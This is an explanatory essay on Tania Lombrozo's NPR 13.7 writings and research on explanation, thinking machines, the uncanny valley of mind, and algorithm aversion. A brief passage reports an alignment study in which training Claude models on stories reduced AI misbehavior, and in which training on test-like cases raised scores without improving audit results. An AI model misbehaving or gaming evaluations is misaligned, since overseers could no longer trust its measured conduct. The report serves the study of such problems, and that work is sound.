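# Tania Lombrozo's NPR essays on minds, machines and explanation

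## The 13.7 blog and Lombrozo's research on explanation

Tania Lombrozo is a cognitive psychologist at Princeton University who studies why people seek explanations, which ones satisfy them, and how asking for explanations changes what they learn. From about 2012 until April 2018, she also wrote for *13.7: Cosmos and Culture*, a science and culture commentary blog at NPR, the American public radio network. A handful of her essays there are about thinking machines, algorithms and learning technology, but many more are about explanation and the public's understanding of science.

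### The blog and its closure

Adam Frank, an astrophysicist at the University of Rochester, and Marcelo Gleiser, a physicist at Dartmouth College, thought up the 13.7 blog in a coffee shop. Frank recalled in NPR's *The True, The Real And The Beautiful* (2018) that they wanted a place in the popular media where practicing scientists could write broadly about science and culture, including religion and human identity, rather than report the latest results. They named it after the age of the universe, then estimated at about 13.7 billion years (now 13.8). In the blog's last months, the contributors were Frank, Gleiser, Lombrozo, the anthropologist Barbara J. King and the philosopher Alva Noë. Ursula Goodenough, Stuart Kauffman and K.C. Cole had also written for it.

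Lombrozo joined 13.7 around 2012. In January of that year she had started another blog, on the science of explanation, at *Psychology Today*, according to Princeton University's *New Explanation Blog at Psychology Today* (2012). She posted on 13.7 most Mondays. King, in her farewell post for NPR (2018), put her own output at about 50 commentaries a year.

NPR told its staff in March 2018 that the blog would close on April 14. Elizabeth Jensen, then NPR's public editor, explained why in a column, *Shifting Opinions* (WSHU, 2018). Sara Kehaulani Goo, the managing editor who announced the decision, told Jensen that the content was good and that the posts often drew an audience. But resources were limited, and the newsroom, which had to produce a great deal on many platforms, was looking for things to stop doing. It probably did not help that the scientists chose their own subjects without coordinating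 with NPR's Science Desk, which had no staff to spare for managing them. NPR's International Desk was adding opinion pieces in the same weeks, so NPR was not giving up on commentary altogether. In *A New Home for 13.7 . . . Make That 13.8*, Gleiser and Frank announced a successor at the magazine *Orbiter*, with the number corrected to 13.8.

Lombrozo's own farewell, NPR's *Giving Notice*, appeared on April 9. In it she compared six years of blogging to carrying a camera. Before moving from Cambridge, Massachusetts, to Berkeley, she had begun photographing her walks to and from work, and the habit of framing things stayed with her more than the pictures did. The blog similarly made her think past "a single academic publication, or a single news cycle." She also cited education research finding that writing helps people learn, a topic close to her laboratory work.

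### What the essays were about

*Tania Lombrozo*, a dated list of the posts kept by New York's public radio station, WNYC, shows how widely their subjects ranged. Five Mondays in the spring of 2015 are a fair sample. On March 30, Lombrozo called for an ice cream flavor in honor of Ruth Bader Ginsburg, and on April 6 she followed up with a post on ice cream activism. Over the next three weeks, she wrote about whether scientific and religious explanations are incompatible, the philosophy of the Web, and why people oppose genetically modified food. In other years she wrote about visual illusions, atheism, gossip, the teaching of evolution, psychology's replication problems and, often, motherhood.

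Few of the essays concern machines, and most of those appeared between September 2014 and April 2015, with a few more in 2016 and 2017. The note at the end of her farewell post describes her subjects as "psychology, cognitive science and philosophy, with occasional forays into parenting and veganism," and does not mention technology.

Lombrozo usually took a new study, separated its findings from the headlines about it, and ended with something still unsettled. WNYC's summary of a July 2016 post, for example, describes a new paper with "a clear verdict" and the important questions that remain open. She also scrutinized her own claims. The WNYC archive shows that when readers objected in 2013 to her remark that weak evidence is still better than none, she devoted the next week's post to their objections.

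### From symbolic systems to explanation

Lombrozo described how she came to the field in a talk for the website Edge, *Learning By Thinking* (2017). As a high school student in San Diego, she read Steven Pinker's *The Language Instinct* and liked the idea that a science of language could be as formal as mathematics. She then went to the office hours of Paul Churchland, a philosopher of mind at the nearby University of California campus, who agreed to let her take his course on the philosophy of cognitive science.

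According to her *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), Lombrozo finished two degrees at Stanford in 2002, one in philosophy and one in Symbolic Systems, a program that combines computer science, linguistics, philosophy and psychology. She earned a doctorate in psychology at Harvard in 2006, with a thesis on explanation, under the developmental psychologist Susan Carey. She taught at the University of California, Berkeley, from 2006 to 2018, so all of the NPR essays date from her time there. In her last three years at Berkeley, she also taught a course called "Sense & Sensibility & Science" with the philosopher John Campbell and the physicist Saul Perlmutter.

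In 2018 she moved to Princeton, where she now directs the Program in Cognitive Science. She also co-directs the university's Natural and Artificial Minds initiative, part of the Princeton Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence, according to *Tania Lombrozo*, the author page on her publisher Hachette's site. Her job now includes work on machines, which were a minor topic on the blog.

Lombrozo has also written a book for general readers, *Why We Ask Why: The Science of Explanation and the Human Drive to Understand*. Apple Books lists its American publication date as October 6, 2026, and describes it as an account of why humans explain, what explaining does for them, and how to do it better.

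### What explaining is for

An explanation answers a "why" or "how" question in a way that helps people understand something, beyond describing it. "The bus is late again" only describes the delay, while "The bus is late because its route crosses the stadium traffic" explains it and lets someone guess which other buses will be late and on which days. Lombrozo uses the word for both the answer and the search for one, and most of her experiments are about the search.

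Explaining an event is less obviously useful than predicting or controlling one, because the event has already happened. In *The Instrumental Value of Explanations* (2011), Lombrozo argued that looking for explanations is useful indirectly, because it leads people to general beliefs that help them in new situations. They can arrive at these beliefs without any new information from outside. For example, a teacher who explains a point aloud may understand it better afterwards, even though nobody has told her anything. Lombrozo calls this "learning by thinking."

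Lombrozo's account of why this works draws on philosophical theories that say explaining something means showing that it is an instance of a general pattern. For example, saying that Bob has a cold because he picked up a germ from somebody else places his cold under a generalization about germs and illness that covers many other cases. If this is right, people who try to explain something have to look for a pattern, and the more cases the pattern covers, the better the explanation. This claim about what people will notice can be tested.

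### Robots with pointy feet

Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, tested it with pictures of eight alien robots, four "glorps" and four "drents." Three of the four glorps had square bodies and three of the four drents had round ones, so a person who went by body shape would sort 75% of the robots correctly. A rule based on feet worked for all eight, since every glorp's feet were pointy and every drent's were flat. But no two robots had the same foot shape, so a learner couldn't find this rule by matching exact shapes and had to arrive at the more abstract idea of pointiness.

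In the first experiment, 150 people studied the robots one at a time, for 50 seconds each, with a sheet showing all eight beside them. Half typed an explanation of why each robot might be a glorp or a drent, and the other half typed a description of it. Everyone then classified new robots for which the two rules gave different answers. Some of these had feet of a shape nobody had seen before, which tested whether people had only memorized particular feet. In a second experiment the comparison group thought aloud, and in a third they studied however they liked.

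If explaining helps only because it makes people pay attention, describing should help about as much. If the benefit comes from putting thoughts into words, thinking aloud should help about as much as explaining. In all three comparisons, people who explained were significantly more likely to discover the rule that covered every robot. Earlier research had given some reason to expect the opposite. It found that explaining why a hypothesis is true makes people believe it more, which could have left the explainers stuck on body shape. In Lombrozo's later summary, most participants found the 75% rule, and the explainers were more likely to keep looking.

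However, the people who explained the robots learned less about the individual robots than the people who described them. Cristine Legare and Lombrozo found a similar tradeoff among preschoolers with a toy made of gears. Children who explained the toy did better on questions about how it worked, while children who only observed it did better on details such as the color of a particular gear.

Later work has narrowed down where the benefit arises. *Explanation Supports Hypothesis Generation in Learning* describes an experiment that separated thinking of a hypothesis from judging it against the evidence, and reports that explaining helps people think of hypotheses.

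### When the rule has exceptions

If explaining leads people to look for broad patterns, it should do harm when the broad pattern is slightly wrong. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder tested this in *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013). They asked 240 people to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two kinds, "Dax" and "Kez." Each vehicle had a unique color, one feature that suggested a cold or a warm climate, and three irrelevant features, such as the number of doors. For half the participants, every Dax had a cold-climate feature and every Kez had a warm-climate one. For the other half, two of the ten vehicles broke this rule.

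Four of the vehicles are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose that the red one and the lime one have swapped their climate features:

| Vehicle | Climate feature | Answer by the rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Drives on glaciers | Dax | Dax |
| Cyan | Drives in jungles | Kez | Kez |
| Red | Used on safaris | Kez | Dax |
| Lime | Heavily insulated | Dax | Kez |

The other six vehicles obey the rule, so a learner who relies on climate gets eight out of ten and never improves. A learner who memorizes colors instead ("the red one is a Dax") can get all ten. Adding "except red and lime" to the rule doesn't work, because the experimenters swapped a randomly chosen pair in every round.

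Participants repeated the set until they classified every vehicle correctly, up to 15 rounds. After each answer they learned the correct category, and then either explained why the vehicle might belong to it or said aloud whatever they were thinking. When the rule had exceptions, 52% of the explainers never had a perfect round, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. Distraction is an unlikely explanation, because later tests showed that the explainers knew more than the other group about which climate features went with which category, though less about the colors. When a new item's color suggested one category and its climate features suggested another, the explainers were more likely to choose the category that matched the climate features.

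A second experiment, with 164 people, used human behavior instead of vehicles. Participants learned which of ten fictional individuals often gave to charity. Age and personality each predicted the answer, either perfectly or with two exceptions, and the name and photograph identified each individual. This time the comparison group expected to explain later, so both groups had the same reason to think an explanation existed. Explaining made no significant difference when the patterns held perfectly, but it increased errors by about half a standard deviation when they had exceptions.

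The 2013 experiments are better evidence that explaining can hurt than that it helps. When the climate rule had no exceptions, the explainers learned a little faster, but the difference could easily have been chance. The robots provide stronger evidence of a benefit. A computer fault also destroyed nearly all the voice recordings, so Williams and colleagues could not check what people had said while explaining. They had to rely on what participants typed at the end, in which the explainers mentioned climate more often and color less.

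I'd be cautious about the exceptions as well.

The experimenters picked the exceptions at random, so asking why could not have turned up a reason for them. Exceptions outside the laboratory often do have a reason, and a learner who keeps asking might find it. These experiments did not test that case.

### The pull of simple answers

People look for simplicity in an explanation as well as breadth. In *What makes an explanation ring true even when it's not?*, an interview about the new book, Milkman (2026) offered Lombrozo the case of a person with blurry vision and an upset stomach. Poor sleep plus a stomach bug would account for both symptoms, and so would a single disease. Lombrozo agreed that the single disease is the simpler explanation because it requires assuming only one cause.

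People will accept a much less likely explanation if it is simpler. In *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference*, Lombrozo reviewed experiments in which participants were told how common certain diseases were, then chose between one disease and two as the explanation for a patient's symptoms. Most did not choose the two-disease explanation until it was ten times as likely as the simple one. Those who chose the simple explanation when it was unlikely to be true also tended to remember that disease as more common than it had been.

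The preference for simpler explanations has limits. When experimenters told them how probable each explanation was, people chose the likelier one, even if it involved two causes. In a version of the task designed for young children, with clearer numbers and a more visible mechanism, children still leaned toward the simple answer, but adults showed no preference for it.

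## What counts as thinking, and why thinking machines unsettle people

In 2015 the website Edge asked a large group of scientists and writers, "What do you think about machines that think?" Three of the contributors to NPR's 13.7 blog, Gleiser, Kauffman and Lombrozo, replied. Lombrozo's answer, *Don’t Be A Chauvinist About Thinking*, was mostly about what counts as thinking. Judging whether a machine thinks requires a standard for thinking, and she doubted the one people were using.

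### Thinking chauvinism

Lombrozo compared a washing machine with a smartphone. People are more willing to say the phone thinks, partly because it is more complex but also, she suggested, because it seems to think more like they do. Human thinking doesn't feel mechanical, and it isn't limited to one task. So people measure machines against adult humans, usually without noticing.

Psychologists had already had to question that standard. Some asked whether Western adults were the right people to study to understand human thinking in general. Others asked whether babies think before they can talk, or whether animals think at all. Lombrozo believed psychology had gained by giving up "thinking chauvinism," the assumption that one's own kind of thinking is the only kind, or always the best. She wanted people to take the same care with machines. Critics sometimes say a computer isn't really thinking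 because it gets its answer by brute force, through sheer quantity of calculation. That may be a good objection, or it may only mean that the computer works differently from a person.

Lombrozo was just as wary of taking present computers as the standard for thinking. Emotions sometimes improve human thinking, and people constantly rely on experts and gadgets, but someone impressed by a laptop might decide that real thinking is unemotional and needs no outside help. She concluded that the best standard lies somewhere between the human one and the "1990s laptop."

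Lombrozo asked whether brute force is an alternative to thinking or a reason to broaden the definition, but did not answer. The only reason her essay gives to exclude the washing machine is that it is so unlike us, a reason she told readers to distrust. The comparison with babies and animals doesn't settle the matter either. Psychologists could ask whether babies think once they dropped the adult standard, but they still needed experiments to find out. Researchers still make the comparison. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) puts the question about machines beside the same question about animals and infants.

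Lombrozo returned to the missing criterion eleven years later, with Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026). They imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations and gets 83% of a test right. The other uses Newton's laws to compute the distance as half the acceleration of gravity times the time squared. It gets only 76% because it ignores air friction. Which program understands falling better?

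If understanding means performing well on this test, the table understands. If it depends on what a system has inside, the equation has the better claim, because it represents how distance depends on time, while the table only lists cases. Chen and colleagues call these the ability-based and model-based accounts. Either account could add a requirement about how the system acquired its ability, or about whether it has any subjective experience. Chen and colleagues don't recommend any of these options over the others. They advise people to specify which one they mean and which system they are describing, since a model working alone may understand different things from one guided by a person.

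Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, offers the kind of criterion Lombrozo's 2015 essay lacked, though it covers understanding and not everything people mean by thinking. According to Freeborn, a system understands something if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the thing it models, and predicts it reliably. Freeborn argues that deep learning systems, the many-layered neural networks behind current AI, often meet this criterion but fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding.

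### Noë's amoeba

Alva Noë, the philosopher on the blog and Lombrozo's colleague at Berkeley, had already set out a criterion for thinking in *Artificial Intelligence, Really, Is Pseudo-Intelligence* (November 2014). He compared Watson, the IBM computer that had beaten human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, to a clock, which keeps time but doesn't know what time it is. In his view, people had used Watson to play *Jeopardy!*, the way they use a clock to tell time, and Watson itself had answered no questions. An amoeba, by contrast, looks for food and keeps itself alive, so some things in its surroundings are good for it and others are not. Noë said he would start worrying when IBM built a machine with "the agency and awareness of an amoeba."

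It would be hard to call this human chauvinism, since few living things are less like an adult human than an amoeba. Noë distinguishes living things from tools, and he counts a machine as a tool until it has needs of its own. A computer could therefore answer every question anyone put to it and still be a tool, like a clock, so nothing a machine accomplishes can count against his view. This also means we can infer little from his criterion about what machines will be able to do. Nor does the criterion support his lack of worry, because a tool can do a lot of damage without having needs of its own.

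In *The Ethics Of The 'Singularity'* (January 2015), Noë challenged the people who did worry. The "singularity" is the supposed point at which machines smarter than people start to build machines smarter still. He had heard the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom say on the radio that we must make sure to give such machines our values. Noë argued that if machines can't have values, we are only talking about making safe appliances. If they can, they must have needs and understand them, which makes them persons, and imposing our values on them amounts to slavery.

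Both halves are weaker than they sound. An appliance that can plan could be very hard to make safe. Parents pass on their values to their children, and few people call that slavery, so Noë would need to explain why shaping a machine's values is more like owning a slave than raising a child. He has not changed his basic view, though. In 2017 he wrote on the blog, in *Is The Concern Artificial Intelligence — Or Autonomy?*, that even the smartest computers are our tools, and Noë (2024) held to that position in *Computers Can't Think*, well after chatbots had become common.

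Lombrozo takes no position on AI risk or regulation in her Edge answer or in her three NPR pieces on machine minds, which are about robots, uncanniness and stories.

### An uncanny valley for thinking

The week after Noë's singularity post, Lombrozo published *Is There Something Uncanny About Machines That Can Think?* (2015). She asked readers to imagine meeting aliens at least as intelligent as people. That would be strange, but she suspected that thinking machines are uncanny in a way that aliens would not be. Aliens would still have biological origins, whereas machines exist only because humans built them and might come to match human abilities while being made of completely different stuff.

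In 1970, the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed the "uncanny valley," the idea that people like robots more as the robots look more human, until the resemblance is close but imperfect and the robots become creepy. Examples usually involve a face or a way of moving, but Lombrozo wondered whether thinking has an uncanny valley too. A chatbot might imitate human conversation well by matching keywords, which is nothing like how people learn or produce language. She suspected that this does bother people, in a way that is "more existential than visceral," because they feel threatened by the idea that human thinking may not be unique, or not so special, rather than disgusted by the chatbot.

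She had talked with a chatbot of roughly this kind a few months earlier. For *Domesticated Robots And The Art Of Being Human* (2014), an interview with the roboticist and artist Alexander Reben, she tried ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitates a psychotherapist by using simple rules to reuse what the user types. When Lombrozo asked what makes us human, she got back a question about whether such questions were often on her mind. She found that talking to it could be intimate, funny and uncanny. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the program at MIT, was disturbed by how quickly normal people developed delusions about it.

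Reben's own work relies on the same habit. He built small robots called BlabDroids that ask strangers personal questions, and people confessed to stealing, lying and cheating. When he showed two mylar balloons attracting and repelling each other, some viewers saw domestic abuse. The psychologist Chabris (2015) suggested in *Why Is It Hard To Think About Thinking Machines?* that people apply their evolved ability to reason about other minds to machines because they have no such intuitive ability for machines.

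People don't always recoil from a machine that seems to have a mind, and they often tell it their secrets. Lombrozo's guess therefore needs an explanation of when the feeling turns unpleasant, which psychologists had begun to test before she wrote.

### Machines that feel and machines that plan

Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, separated two parts of having a mind: experience (the capacity to feel and sense) and agency (the capacity to plan, act and control oneself). They first showed 120 people a twelve-second video of either the humanlike face of a robot called Kaspar or only the wiring at its back. The people who saw the face felt more uneasy and were more inclined to think Kaspar could feel pain and fear, but no more inclined to think it could plan.

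Two further experiments did without the robot. In one, 45 people read about a supercomputer that was merely powerful, could plan and control itself, or could feel hunger and fear. In the other, 44 people read about a man who was normal, couldn't plan, or couldn't feel. Everybody rated their unease from 1 to 5:

| Description | Average unease |
|---|---|
| Powerful but ordinary computer | 1.22 |
| Computer that plans | 1.36 |
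| Computer that feels | 3.27 |
| Normal man | 1.88 |
| Man who cannot plan | 1.98 |
| Man who cannot feel | 2.88 |

This supports the idea that a machine can be uncanny without looking human, since the supercomputer had no face. It fits the rest of Lombrozo's guess less well. The planning computer is the closer of the two to a thinking machine, but it bothered people hardly more than the ordinary one. In a small additional survey comparing people with computers, participants did not regard feeling as more distinctively human than planning. Gray and Wegner argue that people deeply expect humans to feel and machines not to, and are disturbed when something violates that expectation.

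Only about 15 people read each description, most of them around 19 years old, so the exact numbers aren't very reliable. Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) ran four online experiments with descriptions of robots and again found that a robot that could feel was eerier than one that could plan. But they also found that the planning robot was eerier than one described as a mere tool, which makes Lombrozo's idea a little more plausible.

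Stein and Ohler (2017) ran a closer test of her chatbot example in *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*. They had 92 people watch two digital characters hold a friendly, empathic conversation in virtual reality. Everyone saw the same recording, but participants differed in whether they believed that humans or computers controlled the characters, and whether they believed that the characters followed a script or acted on their own. Those who thought they were watching autonomous artificial intelligences found the scene eeriest, even though the groups did not differ in how humanlike or attractive they found the characters.

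The characters performed equally well in every group, so differences in ability don't explain the result well. Such differences may explain much of people's dislike of robots elsewhere. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) points out that today's robots do lack some human abilities, so people who avoid them may be making a reasonable judgment. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with text conversations, in two studies with 492 participants. In emotional exchanges, AI created more closeness than human partners, but only when the researchers labelled it as human.

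Stein's interpretation was close to Lombrozo's. In *Uncanny Valley of the mind* (2017), he told Digital Trends that people dislike it when other beings take over something they consider distinctively human. He also mentioned a more practical fear, that a machine with such abilities might not obey. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and because its characters displayed empathy, it can't show whether intelligence without empathy would have had the same effect.

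### Language models and human uniqueness

More recent experiments measure the threat to human uniqueness directly. In *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had some people read that machines such as ChatGPT have reached a remarkable level of agency, and others that robots, such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner, are still in their infancy. Among the 350 people in the second experiment, those who read about the capable machines agreed more strongly that the line between humans and machines is blurring (5.10 on a 7-point scale, against 4.09).

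They also changed their view of humans. In the first experiment, 240 people rated whether abilities like planning and communication are more essential for robots (1) or for humans (7). The average was 5.20 after reading about the limited robots and 4.65 after reading about the capable ones. Xu and colleagues think that people protect their sense of being special by deciding that whatever machines can now do was never so important to being human. If so, the human standard that Lombrozo warned against changes as machines improve.

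The question they asked leaves some doubt about this, though. It puts robots and humans at opposite ends of a single scale, so someone who has just learned that robots plan well might answer closer to the robot end without thinking any less of human planning. Someone could also agree that a line is blurring without being upset about it.

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) tested whether autonomy or sentience makes AI seem more threatening. In four experiments with 2,702 people, they described an imaginary assistant called Corion. When a breeze cools the room, the autonomous Corion switches itself on and decides to read about wind instead of doing its calculations, while the sentient Corion enjoys the breeze. Sentience did more than autonomy to make people see a mind in Corion and think AIs deserve moral consideration.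 But across the four experiments combined, autonomy did more to make people see AI as a threat.

This apparent reversal of Gray and Wegner's result may arise because they asked people whether they felt creeped out, while Pauketat and colleagues asked whether AI might harm people, including future generations. People may find a machine that feels creepier but be more frightened of one that sets its own goals. Lombrozo's "existential" unease could be either of these reactions, or a reaction to the blurred line that Xu and colleagues measured, and she doesn't distinguish them in her essay.

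She ended it with a line from Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, who wondered whether believing that humans are special has done more damage than a humbler attitude could. There is now some evidence that seeing humans and machines as alike can do harm too. In experiments reported in *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* (Dolan, 2025), people who dealt with machines that showed strong emotional intelligence came to see the machines as more human and other people as less so, which made them more likely to mistreat those people. *LLMorphism* (2026) describes a related belief, that human minds work like language models, and predicts that people who hold it will see workers as easier to replace, though this still needs testing.

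### Learning from stories

In *Are Stories A Key To Human Intelligence?* (June 2016), Lombrozo asked whether stories are entertainment or something that intelligence depends on. To find out, she looked at what AI researchers had hoped to get from them. Roger Schank argued in 1990 that stories guide learning, organize memory and help people generalize. Patrick Winston went further in 2011 with the Strong Story Hypothesis, which puts telling and understanding stories at the center of human intelligence.

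Mark Riedl's proposal was more practical. Computers struggle with the things everybody in a society knows about how to behave, which people rarely write down as rules. Riedl thought that a machine with "narrative intelligence," the ability to tell and understand stories and respond to them emotionally, could learn norms, values and etiquette from stories. He called this enculturation, and said that a machine without narrative intelligence has "an alien sort of intelligence."

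Lombrozo reasoned that if stories could do all this for computers, they may do it for humans as well. This is an argument from analogy, and in 2016 the uses of stories for computers were mostly proposals. In keeping with her earlier warning, she added that intelligence need not involve stories just because human intelligence does.

Young children often miss the moral of a story and remember the surface details instead. In a 2017 laboratory study, Caren Walker and Lombrozo reported that five- and six-year-olds who had to explain parts of a story were better at finding its moral and applying it to a new situation. In some cases, explaining worked better than being told the moral.

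In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues published *Teaching Claude Why*, which tested something like Riedl's idea. The researchers, who work on the Claude models made by the company Anthropic, found that training older versions of Claude on stories of AIs behaving well improved the models' behavior. Training on documents about the character and principles Anthropic wants Claude to have also helped, and training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its misbehavior on one test to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the model's score but didn't improve its results in separate audits.

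A child who remembers a story's details but misses its moral has a similar problem, although it would be a mistake to make much of the resemblance. Anthropic's stories were about how an AI should act, whereas Riedl hoped that machines would absorb human customs in general. Other kinds of training also helped, so the benefit may come more from the reasons and examples in the stories than from the story form.

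### When thinking makes machines worse

By 2025 Lombrozo was testing how far human thinking can serve as a guide to machine thinking. Language models often do better if they write out their reasoning before they answer, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. But sometimes they do worse, and testing every possible task to find out when is impractical. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2025), Liu, Geng, Lombrozo and colleagues used psychology research to identify likely failures. They gave models six kinds of task on which people do worse when they deliberate.

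The models did clearly worse on three of the six tasks when they wrote out their reasoning. One involved picking up statistical patterns that people learn without being able to state them, and another involved visual recognition. The third was sorting things by a pattern that has exceptions. Lombrozo's 2013 experiments had found that explaining leads people to stick with a nearly correct rule in this kind of task.

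Chain-of-thought usually helps, so a method that finds three failures in six attempts is a useful way to search for exceptions, though a poor way to predict what a model will do on any one task. Liu and colleagues noted that the structure of a task can cause similar failures in models and people, so a shared failure doesn't mean that they think alike. If a face is hard to describe in words, for example, describing it will be a bad way for a person or a model to recognize it.

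Later studies also find that more reasoning can hurt models, but not always on the tasks human psychology would suggest. *BrainBench* (2026) tested models on common sense. Extra thinking time helped them work out what a speaker meant in a social situation, but on some simple physics questions it could lead them to abandon a correct first answer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that models failed more often when they reasoned longer about what other people believe or want, and that limiting the length of their reasoning helped. The models also tended to start from the answer choices and work backward to justify one. They did better when they had to reach their own answer before matching it to the options.

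## Judging algorithms and learning apps by the right standard

To use a statistical model, an admissions office only needs to know whether it predicts better than the staff do, not whether it thinks. In three NPR essays between 2015 and 2017, Lombrozo wrote about how people judge forecasting models, medical tests and learning apps, and why they often use the wrong measure.

### Betting against the better forecaster

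In *Embrace Your Inner Algorithm* (March 2015), Lombrozo asked readers to imagine predicting how well applicants to an MBA program will do, using information such as test scores, work experience and interview ratings. Readers can make the predictions themselves or leave them to a model that analysts built from the records of hundreds of past students. The model uses the same information as the readers.

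The task comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments with 2,367 people. The first experiment divided 361 people into four groups. One group made forecasts for 15 past applicants and learned how each had done. Another saw the model's forecasts and the results, a third saw both sets of forecasts, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more applicants, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the correct figure.

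The model missed by about 22 percentiles on average, while people missed by about 27. People would have earned $1.78 using the model and $1.38 on their own. Yet those who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it forecast more accurately than they did. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. People who had seen only their own results were slightly less confident in themselves (2.47, compared with 2.70), but that difference could be due to chance.

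One of the other experiments, with 206 people, changed the payment rule. Two more, run online with 410 and 1,036 people, replaced the applicants with US states, which participants ranked by their number of departing airline passengers. People's errors on this task were nearly twice as large as the model's, and seeing the model at work still made them less likely to choose it. In the last experiment, 354 people chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts, with the same result. Of the people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. In the smaller airline experiment, though, the effect was not statistically significant among those who had seen the model do better.

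Dietvorst and colleagues called this "algorithm aversion," using "algorithm" for any forecasting rule based on evidence. They think people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. In *Why We Judge Algorithmic Mistakes More Harshly Than Human Mistakes*, an NPR interview, Shankar Vedantam predicted that after the first major self-driving car crash, people will ask who thought an algorithm could drive. They will be comparing the car with one that never crashes, when they should compare it with human drivers.

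### A preference or an aversion?

Lombrozo accepted the finding but had two doubts about the name. A preference is not necessarily an aversion, since someone can prefer Thai food to Indian food and still like both. She also wondered whether people think they are using a better algorithm themselves. They may believe, mistakenly, that they have information the model lacks, such as what sort of person chooses a particular major. She ended by asking what makes an algorithm human, and what people think their own decisions are if not rules based on evidence. The first question is close to her worry about thinking chauvinism.

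In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, participants thought people were better than the model at detecting exceptions among MBA students, but not when the task concerned states' airline traffic. That fits Lombrozo's suggestion about background knowledge, because most people know more about students than about airline traffic. But among participants who were equally confident in the model and the human, most bet on the human. They can't have been choosing the method they thought was better, so something like an aversion to algorithms may be involved after all.

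Algorithm aversion may be easy to overcome. In a follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference when people had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, then saw an estimate of 163 pounds (he weighed 164) and could revise their guess. Participants told that the estimate came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way toward it on average, while those told that it came from people moved 30%. At those rates, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would revise to 152 with the algorithm's advice and 149 with the human advice. The pattern was similar when other participants predicted the rank of pop songs, or how attractive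 a person they had read about would find someone in a photograph. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average the researchers expected people to trust the human advice more.

Another of their experiments reused the airline task but did not show participants the model's past performance. When the alternative was a stranger's estimate, 88% of participants bet on the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. This is good evidence for Lombrozo's point that a preference for humans in one setting is not a general aversion to algorithms. The difference also supports her other suggestion, since it shows that people have more faith in their own method than in a stranger's. Experience can make people rely even more on their own judgment. In another experiment, 70 national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any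 source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants.

Recent reviews suggest that the preference depends on the task. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that it varies greatly with context and is often a product of how researchers study it. Another 2025 meta-analysis, which MIT Sloan summarized, covered 163 studies. Co-author Jackson Lu explained in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people favor AI only if they think it is more capable than a human and don't think the decision needs to be personalized. This supports both of Lombrozo's doubts. People who accept AI for one task and refuse it for another are probably not averse to algorithms as such, and a wish for personal treatment suggests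 that they think human judges notice things a formula would miss.

In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) surveyed representative samples in six countries about ten scenarios, most involving serious risks. A strong majority in every country preferred a human decision-maker. But these cases were imagined, whereas Logg's participants had money at stake.

### What people think their own decisions are

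One answer to Lombrozo's closing question is that people assume they understand how they decide, but have never looked closely at it. *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable* (Young, 2022) describes experiments in which Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner tested a version of this. Participants read about a human expert or an algorithm that had to judge a defendant's risk of reoffending, look for disease in a scan, or choose whom to hire from video interviews. They rated their understanding of the decision process higher for the human. Other participants, who first had to explain how the expert or the algorithm would reach the decision, gave lower ratings for both. The drop was larger for the human, and in some cases the difference between the two disappeared.

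People seem to assume that an expert decides the way they would. When participants read that judging the risk of reoffending was easy for non-experts, they felt they understood the human expert better, but not the algorithm. Thinking about how they differed from a radiologist made them less sure they understood the radiologist. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge's *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* found the same illusion of understanding doctors' decisions in experiments with 2,699 people, and concluded that it contributes to resistance to medical AI.

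These results only indirectly support Lombrozo's suggestion that people overrate the human method, because someone can feel they understand a method without thinking it is accurate. *Intuitive judgments of strangers are more popular but not more accurate* measured accuracy. In a survey of 401 people, participants preferred intuition to deliberate reasoning for judging strangers and trusted it more. But in 21,739 judgments by users of a quiz app, the two were equally accurate.

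Lombrozo's later research suggests instead that people want more from a decision than accuracy. In *Deciding to be authentic*, Oktar and Lombrozo (2022) gave 631 people a story about two women, each choosing between two options. Both women had a gut feeling and had also made a careful list, and for each woman both methods favored the same option. One based her choice on her gut feeling and the other on her list. Neither had better information, yet when the choice was a romantic partner, participants thought the woman who followed her gut had chosen more authentically. When the choice was an investment, their judgments of the two women did not reliably differ.

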